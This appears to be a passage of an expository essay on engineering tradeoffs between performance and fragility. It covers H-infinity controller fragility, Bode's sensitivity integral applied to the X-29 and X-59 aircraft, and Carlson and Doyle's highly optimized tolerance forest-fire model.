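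Marques also constructed changes larger than the supposed margin that left the loop stable, both for the arm and for Keel and Bhattacharyya's examples. This is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems, because the margin is the size of the smallest change that destabilizes the loop. Some larger changes should leave it stable, just as a loop can remain stable under model errors beyond the small-gain limit. The thesis concludes that H-infinity methods produce rather robust controllers, but one arm is limited evidence for such a general claim.

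### What is left of the charge

The most extreme numbers came from the way fragility was measured, but the textbook controller is fragile by any measure. Even with perfect coefficients, it would become unstable if the plant were 0.4 percent weaker than the model. The controller is sensitive to its coefficients because the loop runs very close to instability.

Another of the disputed designs, from the same textbook and for a similar plant, shows the same thing in a milder form. Its weight covers errors of 8 percent at low frequencies and up to 80 percent at high frequencies. The controller meets that specification but goes unstable when the plant's gain falls by 8.3 percent. When Moreira and Basilio doubled the low-frequency part of the weight, the loop withstood a fall of 14 percent, and the tolerance for coefficient changes rose from 4.3 to 7.7 percent. However, the limit on high-frequency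 errors fell from 83 to 71 percent.

Moreira and Basilio attribute such cases to mistakes in setting up the problem rather than to H-infinity optimization. That is a fair defence of the method, since a better objective fixed each case they reworked. But the designer specifies which errors to guard against by choosing the objective and the weights. So even if they are right, an optimized controller may have almost no margin against an error the designer left out, and the optimized value will not show this.

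Their own comparison also slightly supports Keel and Bhattacharyya. It shows that the simple controller is close to the optimum of another H-infinity problem, one that guards against errors added to the plant's response. The exact optimum tolerates changes of 7.7 percent in its coefficients, and the simple controller tolerates 11.2 percent. Neither is fragile in practice, but moving from the simple controller to the exact optimum reduced the tolerance for coefficient changes, which the optimization objective did not include.

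Limits on S and T are not always enough, so it helps to check more functions after the design. *On stability, robustness and fragility* (Mäkilä, 2001) gives examples in which these limits do not ensure robustness to errors in the plant and the controller. Doyle and colleagues list four tests, one for each common way of describing a plant error. If the error multiplies the plant's response, the test limits T. If the error adds to the response, the test limits S times the controller, which can be large even when S and T are within their limits.

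## The X-29 and X-59 aircraft: limits on what feedback can protect

No real feedback loop can keep S small at every frequency, so feedback cannot reduce every disturbance. Hendrik Bode, an American engineer who worked on feedback amplifiers, published the reason in 1945. Engineers ran into the same limit in the 1980s when they designed the controls for the X-29, an unusually unstable research aircraft.

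### Bode's integral

The natural logarithm of the size of S, plotted against frequency, is below zero where feedback shrinks disturbances and above zero where it enlarges them. Bode showed that if the plant and the controller are both stable on their own, the areas above and below zero are equal.

total area under ln |S| = 0

If the plant is unstable, the area above zero is larger than the area below it.

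total area under ln |S| = π × (sum of the growth rates of the unstable poles)

Frequencies here are in radians per second (rad/s), and one cycle per second is about 6.3 rad/s. Because of the logarithm, halving S over a band 1 rad/s wide removes as much area as doubling it over another band of the same width adds. A designer can instead raise S by about 7 percent over a band ten times as wide, which adds the same area.

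The rule applies to every linear controller that stabilizes the loop, as long as the loop has at least two more poles than zeros, so that at high frequencies each doubling of the frequency cuts L to about a quarter or less. *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints* (Emami-Naeini and de Roover, 2019) gives an example in which L only halves with each doubling, and the area of reduction exceeds the area of amplification by π/2.

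The plant used earlier to compare gains of 2 and 20 is another exception if the model leaves out its two lags. With k = 20, S is then below 1 at every frequency, and the high gain appears to have no drawback. Once the model includes the lags, the rule applies, and the total area must be π for every k that keeps the loop stable. Raising k from 4 to 10 reduces S for very slow disturbances from a third to a ninth, but raises the peak of S from about 2 to about 5. Actuators, sensors and computers all add lags of this kind, so the rule applies to real loops.

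Feedback reduces a disturbance when its corrections arrive promptly, but at higher frequencies delay makes them arrive about half a cycle late, so they add to the disturbance. A stronger controller increases both effects.

Emami-Naeini and de Roover relate the area to how much feedback speeds up the system. When L falls off quickly enough, feedback can't change the sum of the loop's decay rates, so some motions can die away faster only if others die away more slowly. In the plant with two lags, raising k from 4 to 10 increases one decay rate from 15 to 17.4 per second but lowers the oscillations' decay rate from 2 to 0.8 per second.

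### Available bandwidth

In theory, the resulting increase in S at other frequencies could be negligible, because it can be spread over an unlimited range. A designer could reduce S to a hundredth everywhere below 10 rad/s and offset this with a 1 percent increase over a band of about 4,600 rad/s.

Stein (2003), in *Respect the Unstable*, the printed version of a 1989 lecture, explains why this doesn't work. To hold S just above 1 over such a wide range, L has to shrink very precisely, so the hardware must respond as modelled at all those frequencies. But real structures bend, computers take time to calculate, and actuators lag. Stein defines the available bandwidth as the frequency up to which engineers can keep the real loop close to its design. Beyond it they can only make sure that L is small, which keeps S near 1. Designers can move log sensitivity, which Stein called "dirt", to other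 frequencies but can't get rid of it, so nearly all of the area has to fit below the available bandwidth.

Stein's first example is a stick balanced upright on the hand. A shorter stick falls faster, and its growth rate p is the square root of gravity divided by length. Stein put a person's available bandwidth at about 2 cycles per second, or 12.6 rad/s. If S is constant up to that frequency and 1 above it, the constant is at least exp(πp/12.6). This is about 2 for a 120-centimetre stick and about 4 for a 30-centimetre one, which is high enough that small mistakes can lose the stick.

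### The X-29

Grumman built the X-29 with wings that sweep forward. An aircraft is unstable in pitch when its lift acts ahead of its centre of gravity, because a rising nose increases the lift, which pushes the nose up further. Designers sometimes want this instability because a stable aircraft needs a tail that pushes down, which adds weight and works against the lift. The X-29's designers wanted slight instability at supersonic speeds, but the lift acts further forward at subsonic speeds, which made the aircraft more unstable. At some subsonic speeds, deviations in pitch grew at a rate of about 6 per second, doubling every 0.12 seconds. Stein compares flying it by hand to balancing a stick one foot long.

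Stein's calculation assumes the shape of S that gives the lowest peak. S rises in proportion to frequency up to 3 rad/s, the frequency up to which the designers wanted good performance. It then stays at its peak M up to the available bandwidth of 40 rad/s, and equals 1 beyond that. The area under ln |S| is

3(ln M − 1) + (40 − 3) ln M = 40 ln M − 3

Bode's integral requires this area to be 6π, so

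M = exp((6π + 3)/40) ≈ 1.73

Stein gives M as about 1.75. For a stable aircraft with the same two bandwidths, M would be exp(3/40), or 1.08, so nearly all of the peak comes from the instability.

US military standards specified a phase margin of 45 degrees and a gain margin of a factor of two. A peak of 1.73 guarantees that the loop stays stable if the gain doubles, but guarantees only about 34 degrees of phase margin. When Stein turned the idealized shape into a loop that engineers could build, its best phase margin was 35 degrees. Guaranteeing 45 degrees would have required an available bandwidth of about 82 rad/s, twice what Stein thought the aircraft had.

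Several design teams had already looked for a controller that met the standard, using modern optimization methods that did not show the limit. They argued for years about what the others were doing wrong. None found an acceptable controller, and the X-29 flew only because it received special relief from the specification. The loop response that engineers later measured in flight closely matched Stein's.

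### Where the 40 rad/s came from

Stein attributed the 40 rad/s limit on available bandwidth to fuselage bending and the flight computers' sampling rate. He regarded this bandwidth as a property of the hardware that the controller can't change. In *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, Grauer checked the limit and Stein's explanations against NASA documents and six detailed models of the X-29. The limit was about right, but both explanations were wrong. The first bending modes were at about 70 rad/s, and the computer updated the pitch controls 40 times a second, which was fast enough not to impose the limit.

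The slowest part was the control-surface actuator, which began to lag at about 20 rad/s. The control law partly offset this lag with lead compensation, which reacts to how fast a signal is changing. In one model, the available bandwidth was about 25 rad/s with only the actuator, the airframe and the basic controller. It fell to 16 rad/s when Grauer added the sensor and filters, and rose to about 40 rad/s with the lead compensation. The area under ln |S| was 3.05π in all three cases. The compensation lowered the peak by spreading the same area over a wider band.

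Available bandwidth therefore depends partly on the control law, so it is hard to know before the design exists. An engineer who used the actuator's 20 rad/s early in the project would have predicted a peak of about 3, which, as Grauer notes, would have been too pessimistic for the X-29.

Grauer also calculated the margins directly for three flight conditions, both for the X-29's main digital control system and for its simpler analog backup.

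| Flight condition | Control system | Growth rate (per second) | Peak of S | Phase margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mach 0.26, 4,000 feet | Digital | 1.51 | 1.3 | 49.2° |
| | Backup | 1.52 | 1.3 | 45.6° |
| Mach 0.70, 20,000 feet | Digital | 2.86 | 1.8 | 45.0° |
| | Backup | 3.05 | 1.7 | 39.2° |
| Mach 0.90, 8,000 feet | Digital | 5.12 | 2.7 | 35.0° |
| | Backup | 5.18 | 2.0 | 35.4° |

At Mach 0.90, where the growth rate is closest to Stein's, both phase margins are about 35 degrees, as Stein calculated. But the peaks are well above 1.73, so these loops come closer to instability than Stein's estimate suggests. The digital system at Mach 0.70 has a peak of 1.8 and still reaches a phase margin of 45 degrees. The peak of S sets only a minimum for the phase margin, so Stein's calculation was a good warning that the standard would be hard to meet, not proof that no controller could meet it.

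The two systems at Mach 0.90 also fit Bode's tradeoff. Grauer's curve fits suggest that the digital system suppressed disturbances up to about 10 to 13 rad/s, and the backup only up to about 6 or 7 rad/s. The digital system suppressed disturbances more at low frequencies, but its peak was higher.

### The X-59

NASA and Lockheed Martin developed the X-59 to fly faster than sound with a quieter sonic boom. Like the X-29, it is unstable in pitch, and it moves its main pitch control surface with the same type of actuator. Its worst growth rate is about 3.1 per second, half that of the X-29. But its structure begins to bend at about 33 rad/s, also about half the X-29's figure, which made the controller's usable frequency band too narrow for the simple lead compensation that had helped the X-29's backup system.

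Grauer tried Stein's formula on the X-59, using linear models of 203 flight conditions in the aircraft's most unstable configuration. Estimates based on the hardware put the available bandwidth at 25 rad/s and the performance bandwidth between 1 and 10 rad/s. For the worst growth rate, the formula then gives a peak of S between 1.5 and 2.2. The models' peaks were mostly higher, and Grauer's average curve through them gives about 2.7 at that growth rate.

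Estimating the available bandwidth from a finished design didn't help much. For one flight condition, at Mach 1.39 and 52,300 feet, Grauer fitted two idealized shapes to the same curve of S and got available bandwidths of 15.7 and 31.1 rad/s. The peak depends exponentially on the available bandwidth, so a twofold uncertainty makes the formula nearly useless for setting margins. Grauer concluded that Stein's method gives useful insight but is too imprecise for control design, and that engineers should still calculate the margins directly from detailed models.

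The directly calculated margins were acceptable under lower requirements that the project had worked out for the X-59's own mission. The project had started with the general requirements for military aircraft but found them hard to meet in parts of the flight envelope. Grauer's maps of the envelope include areas with phase margins of 40, 35 and 30 degrees.

The flight record so far is consistent with these calculations. The X-59 had flown more than 40 times by the end of October 2026 (AIN, *X-59 Heads to Florida as NASA Marks One-year First-flight Anniversary*, 2026). It first flew supersonically on 5 June (Hatfield, *NASA's X-59 Aircraft Flies Supersonic for First Time*, 2026) and reached Mach 1.4 at 55,000 feet a week later (Aviation Week, *NASA X-59 Flies At Mach 1.4 ‘Mission Conditions’*, 2026). In early October, NASA (2026) published a cockpit display showing Mach 1.53. NASA took ownership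 of the aircraft on 18 November after an acceptance review (D'Urso, *NASA Takes Ownership of X-59 QueSST After Acceptance Review*, 2026). The reported speeds and altitudes are within the range the engineers had simulated, up to Mach 1.7 and 60,000 feet. The flights therefore support the calculated margins but provide little evidence about conditions nobody analysed.

### The Gripen and local stability

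All of these margins assume small movements. Control surfaces can move only so far and so fast, and once they reach those limits, a large enough deviation in an unstable aircraft will grow faster than they can correct it. Stein calls such loops only locally stable, meaning they recover from small upsets but diverge after larger ones.

The plant used earlier, in which the rate of change of y is y + u, shows where the boundary comes from. Suppose the control u starts at zero and can change by at most 1 per second. If the deviation y starts at 0.9, moving the control at full speed brings it back. If it starts at 1.1, no controller can recover it, because the deviation grows faster than the control can build up. Doubling the growth rate cuts the largest recoverable deviation to a quarter. The gain margin, the phase margin and the peak of S don't determine this boundary, because they describe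 the loop only while the control stays within its limits.

Stein simulated the X-29 loop with rate-limited control surfaces. The aircraft responded normally to small commands, though it overshot by about 100 percent. Once commands were large enough to move the surfaces at their maximum rate, a slight further increase made the aircraft diverge.

On 2 February 1989, a prototype of the Swedish Saab JAS 39 Gripen crashed while landing on one of its first test flights. The pilot had only minor injuries. Like the X-29, the Gripen was unstable in pitch, but its instability grew about half as fast. Stein cites press reports that the control hardware had not malfunctioned and that the control laws became unstable when the control surfaces reached their rate limits. Stein gave this account before the official investigation had published its final conclusions, so the account is only provisional evidence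 of the cause.

The Gripen and the X-29 each had a control system with three digital channels and three analog backups. Two working channels can outvote a third that fails, but identical channels can share a design error, as the Ariane 5's computers did. The X-29's backups therefore used different hardware and simpler control laws. This design protects well against failures in the electronics, but it cannot make the control surfaces move faster.

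Saab redesigned the control laws after the crash. Stein points out that a rate limit effectively lowers the available bandwidth for large movements, since a control surface can follow an oscillating command only if the command's amplitude times its frequency stays below the limit. Designing for a lower bandwidth helps with large upsets, but by Bode's integral it makes the aircraft worse at suppressing small disturbances. Stein therefore expected only limited improvement.

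Without a controller, the Gripen would have diverged after any upset, so feedback didn't make its airframe more fragile. A better comparison is with a naturally stable aircraft, which tends to return to its original attitude without any fast-moving surfaces. Before designers could rely on automatic controls, most of them built aircraft this way and accepted the extra weight and lost lift. Once they trusted feedback, they could give up natural stability for efficiency. Their new aircraft handled ordinary disturbances well but depended on the controller always being fast enough.

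### Is fragility conserved?

Bode's integral conserves only the area under ln |S| in a linear loop, and the same area can correspond to very different amounts of harm. The integral therefore doesn't show that fragility itself is conserved, or that every protection creates an equal weakness somewhere else.

The harm from amplification depends partly on which disturbances occur. Ruth, Lebsock and Dennehy, in *What's New is What's Old*, describe how engineers retuned the controls of SORCE, a satellite launched in 2003 to measure solar radiation. After an early retuning, the loop had a phase margin of 45 degrees and a gain margin of about 2.4, which most engineers would have accepted. But noise from the star-tracking sensors fell in the band where S was above 1, and the loop amplified it. The engineers then halved the control bandwidth. This weakened the protection against slow disturbances,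 but the satellite pointed much more accurately, and its margins rose to 60 degrees and about 5.6. The total area was zero before and after the change, but the engineers had moved the amplification away from the frequencies where it did the most harm.

That kind of move requires knowing about the disturbances. If the engineers had known nothing about the star-tracker noise and had followed the usual advice to maximize bandwidth while keeping reasonable margins, the problem would have remained. For this reason, Ruth and colleagues recommend plotting S together with the expected disturbances. An unexpected disturbance can still fall in the band where S is high, and a controller tuned more tightly to the expected ones may amplify it more.

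Better hardware also relaxes the limit. It can give the designer a wider band over which to spread the same area. If the X-29's available bandwidth had been 80 rad/s instead of 40, Stein's formula would give a peak of 1.31 instead of 1.73. Moving the centre of gravity forward would make the aircraft less unstable and reduce the area itself. Ruth and colleagues compare three simple models of booster or missile airframes, one stable and two unstable. Stabilizing the most unstable one, with a growth rate of 12.9 per second, left the designer almost no freedom, and the gain could rise by only about 65 to 70 percent or fall by 40 percent before the loop became unstable. They conclude that the only real remedy is often to improve the plant, for instance with faster actuators or higher sampling rates.

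Bode's integral also does not apply to unexpected events that make the linear model invalid. It does not determine the largest upset the Gripen could survive, and a change to the control laws could alter that maximum without changing the integral's value.

A tradeoff between performance and fragility does appear in some systems that nobody designed as feedback controllers. Pasqualetti, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Fragility Limits Performance in Complex Networks*, studied networks whose parts, or nodes, influence one another linearly, such as simplified models of species in an ecosystem. They measure robustness by r, the size of the smallest change to the network's links that would make it unstable. They measure responsiveness by how strongly the network's state reacts, on average, to signals that enter at certain nodes. If the influence between any two nodes is equally strong in both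 directions, they prove that

responsiveness ≤ (share of nodes that receive signals) × 1/(2r)

For a single node whose deviations die away at rate a, r equals a and responsiveness is exactly 1/(2a). When deviations die away slowly, each signal has a longer-lasting effect, but a smaller change is enough to make deviations grow. The limit on responsiveness is looser for networks with unequal influences, but it still falls as r rises if the inequality between influences stays bounded.

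Pasqualetti and colleagues also tested the tradeoff on three kinds of simplified models. When an algorithm rearranged the links in model ecosystems to increase the total abundance of species, the networks became more responsive and more fragile. In model networks of neurons, an algorithm made an initially unstable network more robust but less responsive. In lines of vehicles that follow a leader at equal distances, both responsiveness and fragility rose with speed.

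This suggests that in other fields, too, optimizing for performance can create fragility, but the result is weaker than a conservation law because the formula only limits how responsive a robust network can be. A network can be both unresponsive and fragile, and a redesign could then improve one or both without any loss. The measure of responsiveness also counts reactions to random noise as well as to useful signals, so some of the performance lost in making a network robust may not be worth having.

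## The model forest of Carlson and Doyle

The theory of highly optimized tolerance (HOT) began with a model of a forest on a square grid, in which the designer decides only which cells get trees. The model has no feedback loop, so Bode's integral does not apply to it. Carlson and Doyle describe it as "at best remotely connected with forest management". They used it because it seemed the simplest setting in which optimizing against a known hazard produces both robustness and fragility.

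### One spark on a 32 by 32 grid

Each of the grid's 1,024 cells either holds a tree or is empty. A single spark lands on a cell. Nothing burns if the cell is empty, but if it holds a tree, the fire spreads from each burning tree to any tree directly above, below, left or right of it until the whole connected cluster has burned. The yield is the share of cells that still hold trees afterwards, averaged over all the places where the spark might land. It equals the initial density of trees minus the average share of the grid that burns.

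The forester knows how likely the spark is to land in each cell, but not which cell it will hit. In Carlson and Doyle's main example, sparks are most likely in the top left corner, and their probability falls off down and to the right like the tail of a Gaussian. More than nine in ten sparks land in the 8 by 8 block in that corner, which is a sixteenth of the grid.

Random planting gives a baseline. Suppose every cell gets a tree with the same probability. At low densities the clusters are small, a fire burns very little, and the yield is almost equal to the density. On a large grid this changes abruptly at a critical density of about 59 percent, when one cluster stretches across the whole forest. If that cluster covers a share P of the grid, the spark hits it with probability P and then burns a share P, so

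yield = density − P²

At a density of 80 percent, nearly every tree belongs to the big cluster. A spark then burns about 64 percent of the grid on average and leaves trees on about 16 percent. The best random forest is therefore near the critical density, and on a large grid its yield can't exceed about 0.59. Where the sparks land doesn't affect this result, because a random forest is on average the same everywhere.

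### Planting each tree where it helps most

Carlson and Doyle's forester starts with an empty grid. For each empty cell, the forester calculates the expected yield with a tree there, then plants the tree in the best cell and repeats the calculation for the next tree. The yield keeps rising after the density passes 59 percent, because the forester leaves a cell empty when a tree there would connect clusters that are better kept apart. The yield peaks above 0.9 and falls once the only cells left to plant are the ones that stop fires.

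The forester compares only about a hundred of the roughly 10¹⁴³ possible layouts for a grid of this size at 90 percent density. Other methods give similar results. In one version, the forester can clear only straight lines across the whole grid, and chooses how many and where. In a later paper, Carlson and Doyle found that even a small amount of design is enough to produce HOT states.

The finished forest consists of compact patches of trees separated by firebreaks, which are unbroken lines of empty cells. The firebreaks are densest in the top left corner, where they divide the forest into small patches. Where sparks are rare, the forester uses few cells for firebreaks, so the patches are large.

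Carlson and Doyle list four features of HOT systems, and the forest has all of them. It performs well and withstands the hazard its designer expected. It is hypersensitive to design flaws and unexpected hazards. Its layout is specialized and structured in a way that random planting would almost never produce. Finally, its fire sizes follow a power law. Carlson and Doyle consider the power law the least important of the four, since random forests near the critical density have one too, but it attracted much of the later research.

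### Why thin-tailed sparks give heavy-tailed fires

A Gaussian has thin tails, meaning that probability falls extremely fast away from the centre. It is not obvious why sparks with this distribution should cause fires whose sizes follow a power law, in which very large fires have a non-negligible probability. Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002) explained this in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* using a continuum version of the model, which replaces the cells with a smooth landscape.

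Let p be the density of sparks at some place and s the size of the patch around it, with the whole forest having size 1. The number of dimensions is d, which is 2 for a forest and 1 for a single line of trees. A spark at that place burns s, so the expected loss to fire is the average of s over the distribution of sparks. Smaller patches reduce this loss but need more firebreaks. The length of firebreak per unit of area is proportional to s^(−1/d), so in two dimensions a patch with four times the area needs half as much firebreak for each hectare. The yield is

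Y = 1 − ∫ p·s − a·g·d ∫ s^(−1/d)

where both integrals run over the whole forest, a is the cost of a unit of firebreak, and g depends on the shape of the patches.

The forester can now choose the best s for each place separately. Making the patch slightly larger raises the expected fire loss at a rate p and saves firebreak at a rate a·g·s^(−(1+1/d)). At the optimum the two rates are equal, which gives

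s = (a·g/p)^(d/(d+1))

The patch size is therefore proportional to p^(−d/(d+1)), or p^(−2/3) in two dimensions. Where sparks are 1,000 times rarer, patches are 100 times larger. Their larger area catches more sparks, so each burns only 10 times less often than a patch in the riskier place.

To get the distribution of fire sizes, we need the probability that a fire has size s or more. Such fires start wherever the spark density is at or below a·g·s^(−(1+1/d)). For a Gaussian in two dimensions, the share of sparks that land where the density is below a given level exactly equals that level divided by the peak density. The table shows how this share changes with distance from the centre.

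| Distance from the centre (standard deviations) | Spark density, relative to the peak | Patch size, relative to the centre | Share of fires at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.0 | 1/8 | 4 | 1/8 |
| 3.7 | 1/1,000 | 100 | 1/1,000 |
| 5.3 | 1/1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1/1,000,000 |

The last column equals the second, and the patch size is a fixed power of the second, so the share of fires of size s or more is proportional to s^(−3/2). Distance doesn't appear in this relationship. Sparks become rare very quickly as the distance increases, but the optimal patches grow just as quickly, and the two effects combine into a power law. A fire ten times larger is about 32 times rarer. In d dimensions the slope of this cumulative distribution, plotted on logarithmic scales, is

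−(1 + 1/d)

For many other thin-tailed distributions of sparks, the slope is the same apart from a slowly varying correction. If the spark distribution has a power-law tail, the slope for fires depends on the slope of that tail, and large fires become more common.

Newman and colleagues checked the result by planting trees one at a time on a line of 10,000 cells and on a 128 by 128 grid. The slopes agreed well with the predicted −2 and −3/2. But Carlson and Doyle's own two-dimensional simulations had given a slope of about −1. Newman and colleagues were unsure why, and suggested that the earlier simulations might have had too few data points.

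The slope also depends on how many firebreaks the forester can afford. The continuum version treats patch size as varying smoothly from place to place, which is reasonable only if the patches are small. Manning, Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes*, studied a line of trees with a limited number of firebreaks and a spark density that falls exponentially from one end. With a slightly altered cost that keeps the algebra simple, each patch determines the length of the next one:

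next length = e^(this length) − 1

Lengths are in units of the sparks' average distance from the end of the line. If the first patch has length 0.5, the next five are about 0.65, 0.91, 1.5, 3.4 and 30 long. Only about 1 spark in 1,100 lands beyond the fifth patch, and the optimal design leaves everything there almost undivided. Manning and colleagues found that the slope is −2 among the small patches, as in the continuum version, but approaches −1 among the large ones. In a related model with a fixed budget of firebreaks, the slope is −1/d. The difference in slope matters when researchers compare the theory with real fires.

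### Self-organized criticality

Power laws already had a popular explanation in self-organized criticality, which the physicists Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld proposed in 1987. In this theory, simple local rules bring a system to a critical point without anyone adjusting it. *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance* (Vorobeychik, Mayo and colleagues, 2011) compares the theory with HOT in the forest model. In the self-organized version, nobody plans the forest. Trees sprout at random in empty cells, and lightning usually strikes every cell with equal probability. Growth joins clusters of trees, fires remove them, and the forest settles into a critical state in which fire sizes follow a power law.

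Unlike the optimized forest, the resulting forest has fairly low density and yield, and its clusters are ragged and similar at every scale, with no deliberate firebreaks. The HOT forest is denser than the critical density, and Carlson and Doyle stress that its power law appears over a range of densities. Large fires are also much less common in HOT. *Power Laws, Highly Optimized Tolerance, and Generalized Source Coding* (Doyle and Carlson, 2000) gives a cumulative slope of about −0.15 for the standard self-organized model, which makes a fire ten times larger only about 1.4 times rarer. Adding dimensions makes the power law steeper in self-organized criticality and shallower in HOT.

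Even the power law of the self-organized forest is in some doubt. *A Reaction-Diffusion Model of Cholinergic Retinal Waves*, which applies a forest-fire model to nerve activity in the eye, notes that larger simulations showed the power law was temporary and did not describe the model's long-run behaviour.

The two theories also differ on where large fires start. In a self-organized forest, any spark can start one, because the whole forest is close to critical, and moving a few trees doesn't change the statistics. In an optimized forest, large fires start in places where the forester decided that protection wasn't worthwhile. Carlson and Doyle suggest a test based on this difference. A system is probably HOT if its behaviour changes radically when its parts are slightly rearranged or when its specialized parts are replaced with random ones.

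### When the sparks move

The forester's layout is optimal for one distribution of sparks. Carlson and Doyle calculated that when uniform sparks, which are equally likely to land on any cell, hit a forest designed for Gaussian ones, the frequency of a fire rises in proportion to its size. A uniform spark is 20 times as likely to hit a patch of 200 cells as a patch of 10, but the forester had expected sparks to land rarely in the larger patch.

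This proportionality applies to individual patches, and the greater number of small patches partly offsets it. In the continuum version designed for Gaussian sparks, patches of 1 to 10 units cover the same total area as patches of 10 to 100 units, so uniform sparks make fires in the two ranges equally common. Under the sparks the forester planned for, fires in the second range would be 32 times rarer. Under uniform sparks, the average loss comes mainly from the largest patches.

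That is far worse than the forest's own planned performance. Whether the optimized forest also does worse than a random one under the same uniform sparks depends on its largest patch. If the optimized forest has a density of 0.93 and its largest patch covers a third of the grid, uniform sparks burn at most 31 percent of the grid on average. The yield is then at least 0.62, better than any random forest on a large grid. If the largest patch instead covers 70 percent of the grid, uniform sparks burn at least 49 percent on average, and the yield is at most 0.44, which a random forest near the critical density could beat. "Hypersensitivity" in Carlson and Doyle's sense therefore doesn't establish that the optimized forest is worse off than a random one.

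Vorobeychik and colleagues compared several optimized forests. They divided a 128 by 128 grid into equal square plots and gave each plot to a separate owner, who planted it to maximize the number of surviving trees on that plot minus the cost of planting. The forest with one owner is the HOT forest, and the others had between 4 and 16,384 owners. All the owners planned for lightning centred on the top left corner. The researchers then moved the centre to a random location and measured how well the same forests did, repeating this 30 to 80 times.

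The forest with one owner was more fragile than the forests with 16 to 1,024 owners. A single owner puts nearly all the firebreaks near the top left corner. With many owners, each must also guard against fires spreading from a neighbour's land, so owners far from the corner clear firebreaks too. Those extra firebreaks are wasteful if lightning strikes where expected, but they help wherever else it strikes.

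When planting was free, this extra protection reduced the total yield under the expected lightning only slightly as long as there were fewer than 256 owners, particularly if the lightning was spread widely. Beyond that, the yield fell steeply. With one cell per owner and free planting, nobody has a reason to leave a gap, so the grid fills with trees and a single strike burns everything. In the intermediate range, the forests were robust to the expected lightning and not very fragile to a change in it. Highly optimized performance and low fragility are therefore harder to achieve together than separately, but the model doesn't fix how much of one must be given up to gain more of the other. Even under the expected lightning, however, the largest fires were bigger in the forests with more owners.

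### Rare sparks and unexpected sparks

A forester who optimizes for a whole distribution of sparks takes some account of rare ones, because the distribution includes them with a small probability. In *Mutation, specialization, and hypersensitivity in highly optimized tolerance*, Zhou, Carlson and Doyle (2002) tested how much this matters by letting forests evolve. They started with 1,000 random forests on 16 by 16 grids. Each forest produced two offspring per generation, with occasional random changes to single cells, and only the best 1,000 survived. A forest also died if fewer than 40 percent of its cells held trees after a fire.

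Half of the original forests were "hares", which the simulation scored on the outcome of one spark per generation. The other half were "tortoises", scored on their average yield over every possible spark. Sparks were again most common in the top left corner. Both types evolved firebreaks there, but only the tortoises kept one closer to the bottom right corner, where sparks were rare.

To stop either type from disappearing, the simulation reserved 50 places for each. For long periods no rare spark landed, and the hares took nearly all the other places because they had more trees. Then a spark would land near the bottom right corner and burn so much of each hare forest that the hares fell back to their reserved 50. The tortoises survived and multiplied until the hares outcompeted them again.

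The tortoises optimize for the full distribution of sparks, as Carlson and Doyle's forester does. Their survival shows that doing so protects against a rare hazard when the distribution represents it correctly. The hares in effect optimized only for sparks that had landed recently. Zhou and colleagues also evolved forests under uniform sparks, and these developed a roughly even grid of firebreaks. An optimized forest's vulnerability therefore depends heavily on which sparks it was optimized for.

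### A tree in a firebreak

The second fragility is to flaws in the firebreaks, and it exists even if the sparks don't change. If one cell of a firebreak contains a tree, fire can cross the break, and the two patches on either side become one.

For example, suppose a patch of 10 trees catches 10 percent of the sparks and a neighboring patch of 200 trees catches only 0.1 percent. The expected loss per spark is 10 × 0.1 + 200 × 0.001, or 1.2 trees. Planting one tree in the firebreak between them creates a patch of 211 trees that catches slightly more than 10 percent of the sparks, and the expected loss jumps to about 21 trees. Most of the increase comes from fires that start in the small patch and can now spread to the large one, which only the firebreak had protected. In a random forest, small changes like this don't alter the distribution of fires.

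Optimization makes the forest vulnerable to this flaw because it removes spare protection. If every firebreak works perfectly, a second row of empty cells stops no additional fires and takes up space where trees could grow, so a forester who maximizes the yield will plant trees there. With two empty rows, a single misplaced tree would have done almost no harm.

The forester can guard against such flaws, or against several sparks at once, by including them in the problem and accepting a lower yield. Carlson and Doyle mention that engineers commonly stop short of the maximum. In one of their somewhat less dense forests, the area where sparks are common has many single trees surrounded by empty cells in a checkerboard pattern. Fire sizes in that forest still follow a power law.

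### Two regions with one budget

Doyle and Carlson later removed the geometry and kept only the allocation problem. Each kind of event has a probability, and the designer divides a fixed budget of resources among them to keep the losses small. The same formulas can describe firebreaks in a forest or links on a website.

The simplest case has two regions. The loss from a fire in a region is 1 divided by the resources spent there, and the total budget is 1. A fire starts in region A with probability 0.9 and in region B with probability 0.1. If A receives r, the expected loss is

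0.9/r + 0.1/(1 − r)

The expected loss is at its minimum when moving a little of the budget from one region to the other would not change it, so 0.9/r² = 0.1/(1 − r)². Each region's resources are then proportional to the square root of its probability, a ratio of 3 to 1, so A gets 0.75 and B gets 0.25. The expected loss is 0.9/0.75 + 0.1/0.25 = 1.6. An even split would give 2.0, so knowing the probabilities reduces the loss by a fifth.

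If the probabilities reverse, the optimized allocation has an expected loss of 0.1/0.75 + 0.9/0.25, or 3.73. The even split still has an expected loss of 2.0, because it gives the same result wherever the fire starts. Here the optimized design does worse than the even split when its assumptions fail, and the difference is much larger than its advantage when they hold.

The optimized allocation can tolerate a moderate error, however. If region A's true probability is q, the expected loss is 4 − 2.67q, which is below 2.0 as long as q is above 0.75. The forester could overestimate A's risk by just under 15 percentage points and still do better than with an even split.

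Doyle and Carlson point out that wrong probabilities can misallocate resources "sometimes with disastrous effects", especially when a designer underestimates a rare event that receives few resources. They add that more finely tuned designs perform better but potentially carry more risk. In this example, tuning lowers the loss by 0.4 relative to the even split when the probabilities are right and raises it by 1.73 when they reverse. The optimized allocation therefore still gives a lower loss on average if the forester thinks the chance of a reversal is less than about 19 percent.

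### An average over one distribution

Like an LQG designer, this forester optimizes an average, the yield under a single trusted distribution of sparks, and does not hedge. The forester isn't risk-averse either, unlike the one in COLD, a variant of the model that Newman and colleagues built. We therefore can't simply assume that an agent that plans for the worst case would share HOT's fragility.

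In the two-region example, suppose a hedging forester believes only that region A's probability lies between 0.7 and 0.9. The worst case for any sensible allocation is 0.7, because that value puts the most fires in region B, which is less protected. The best allocation for that case gives about 0.60 to A and 0.40 to B. If the probability is actually 0.9, its expected loss is 1.74, slightly more than the optimizer's 1.6. If the probabilities reverse, which is far outside the forester's set, its loss is 2.44 compared with the optimizer's 3.73, although the even split would do better still. A forester whose set includes every possible probability would choose the even split.

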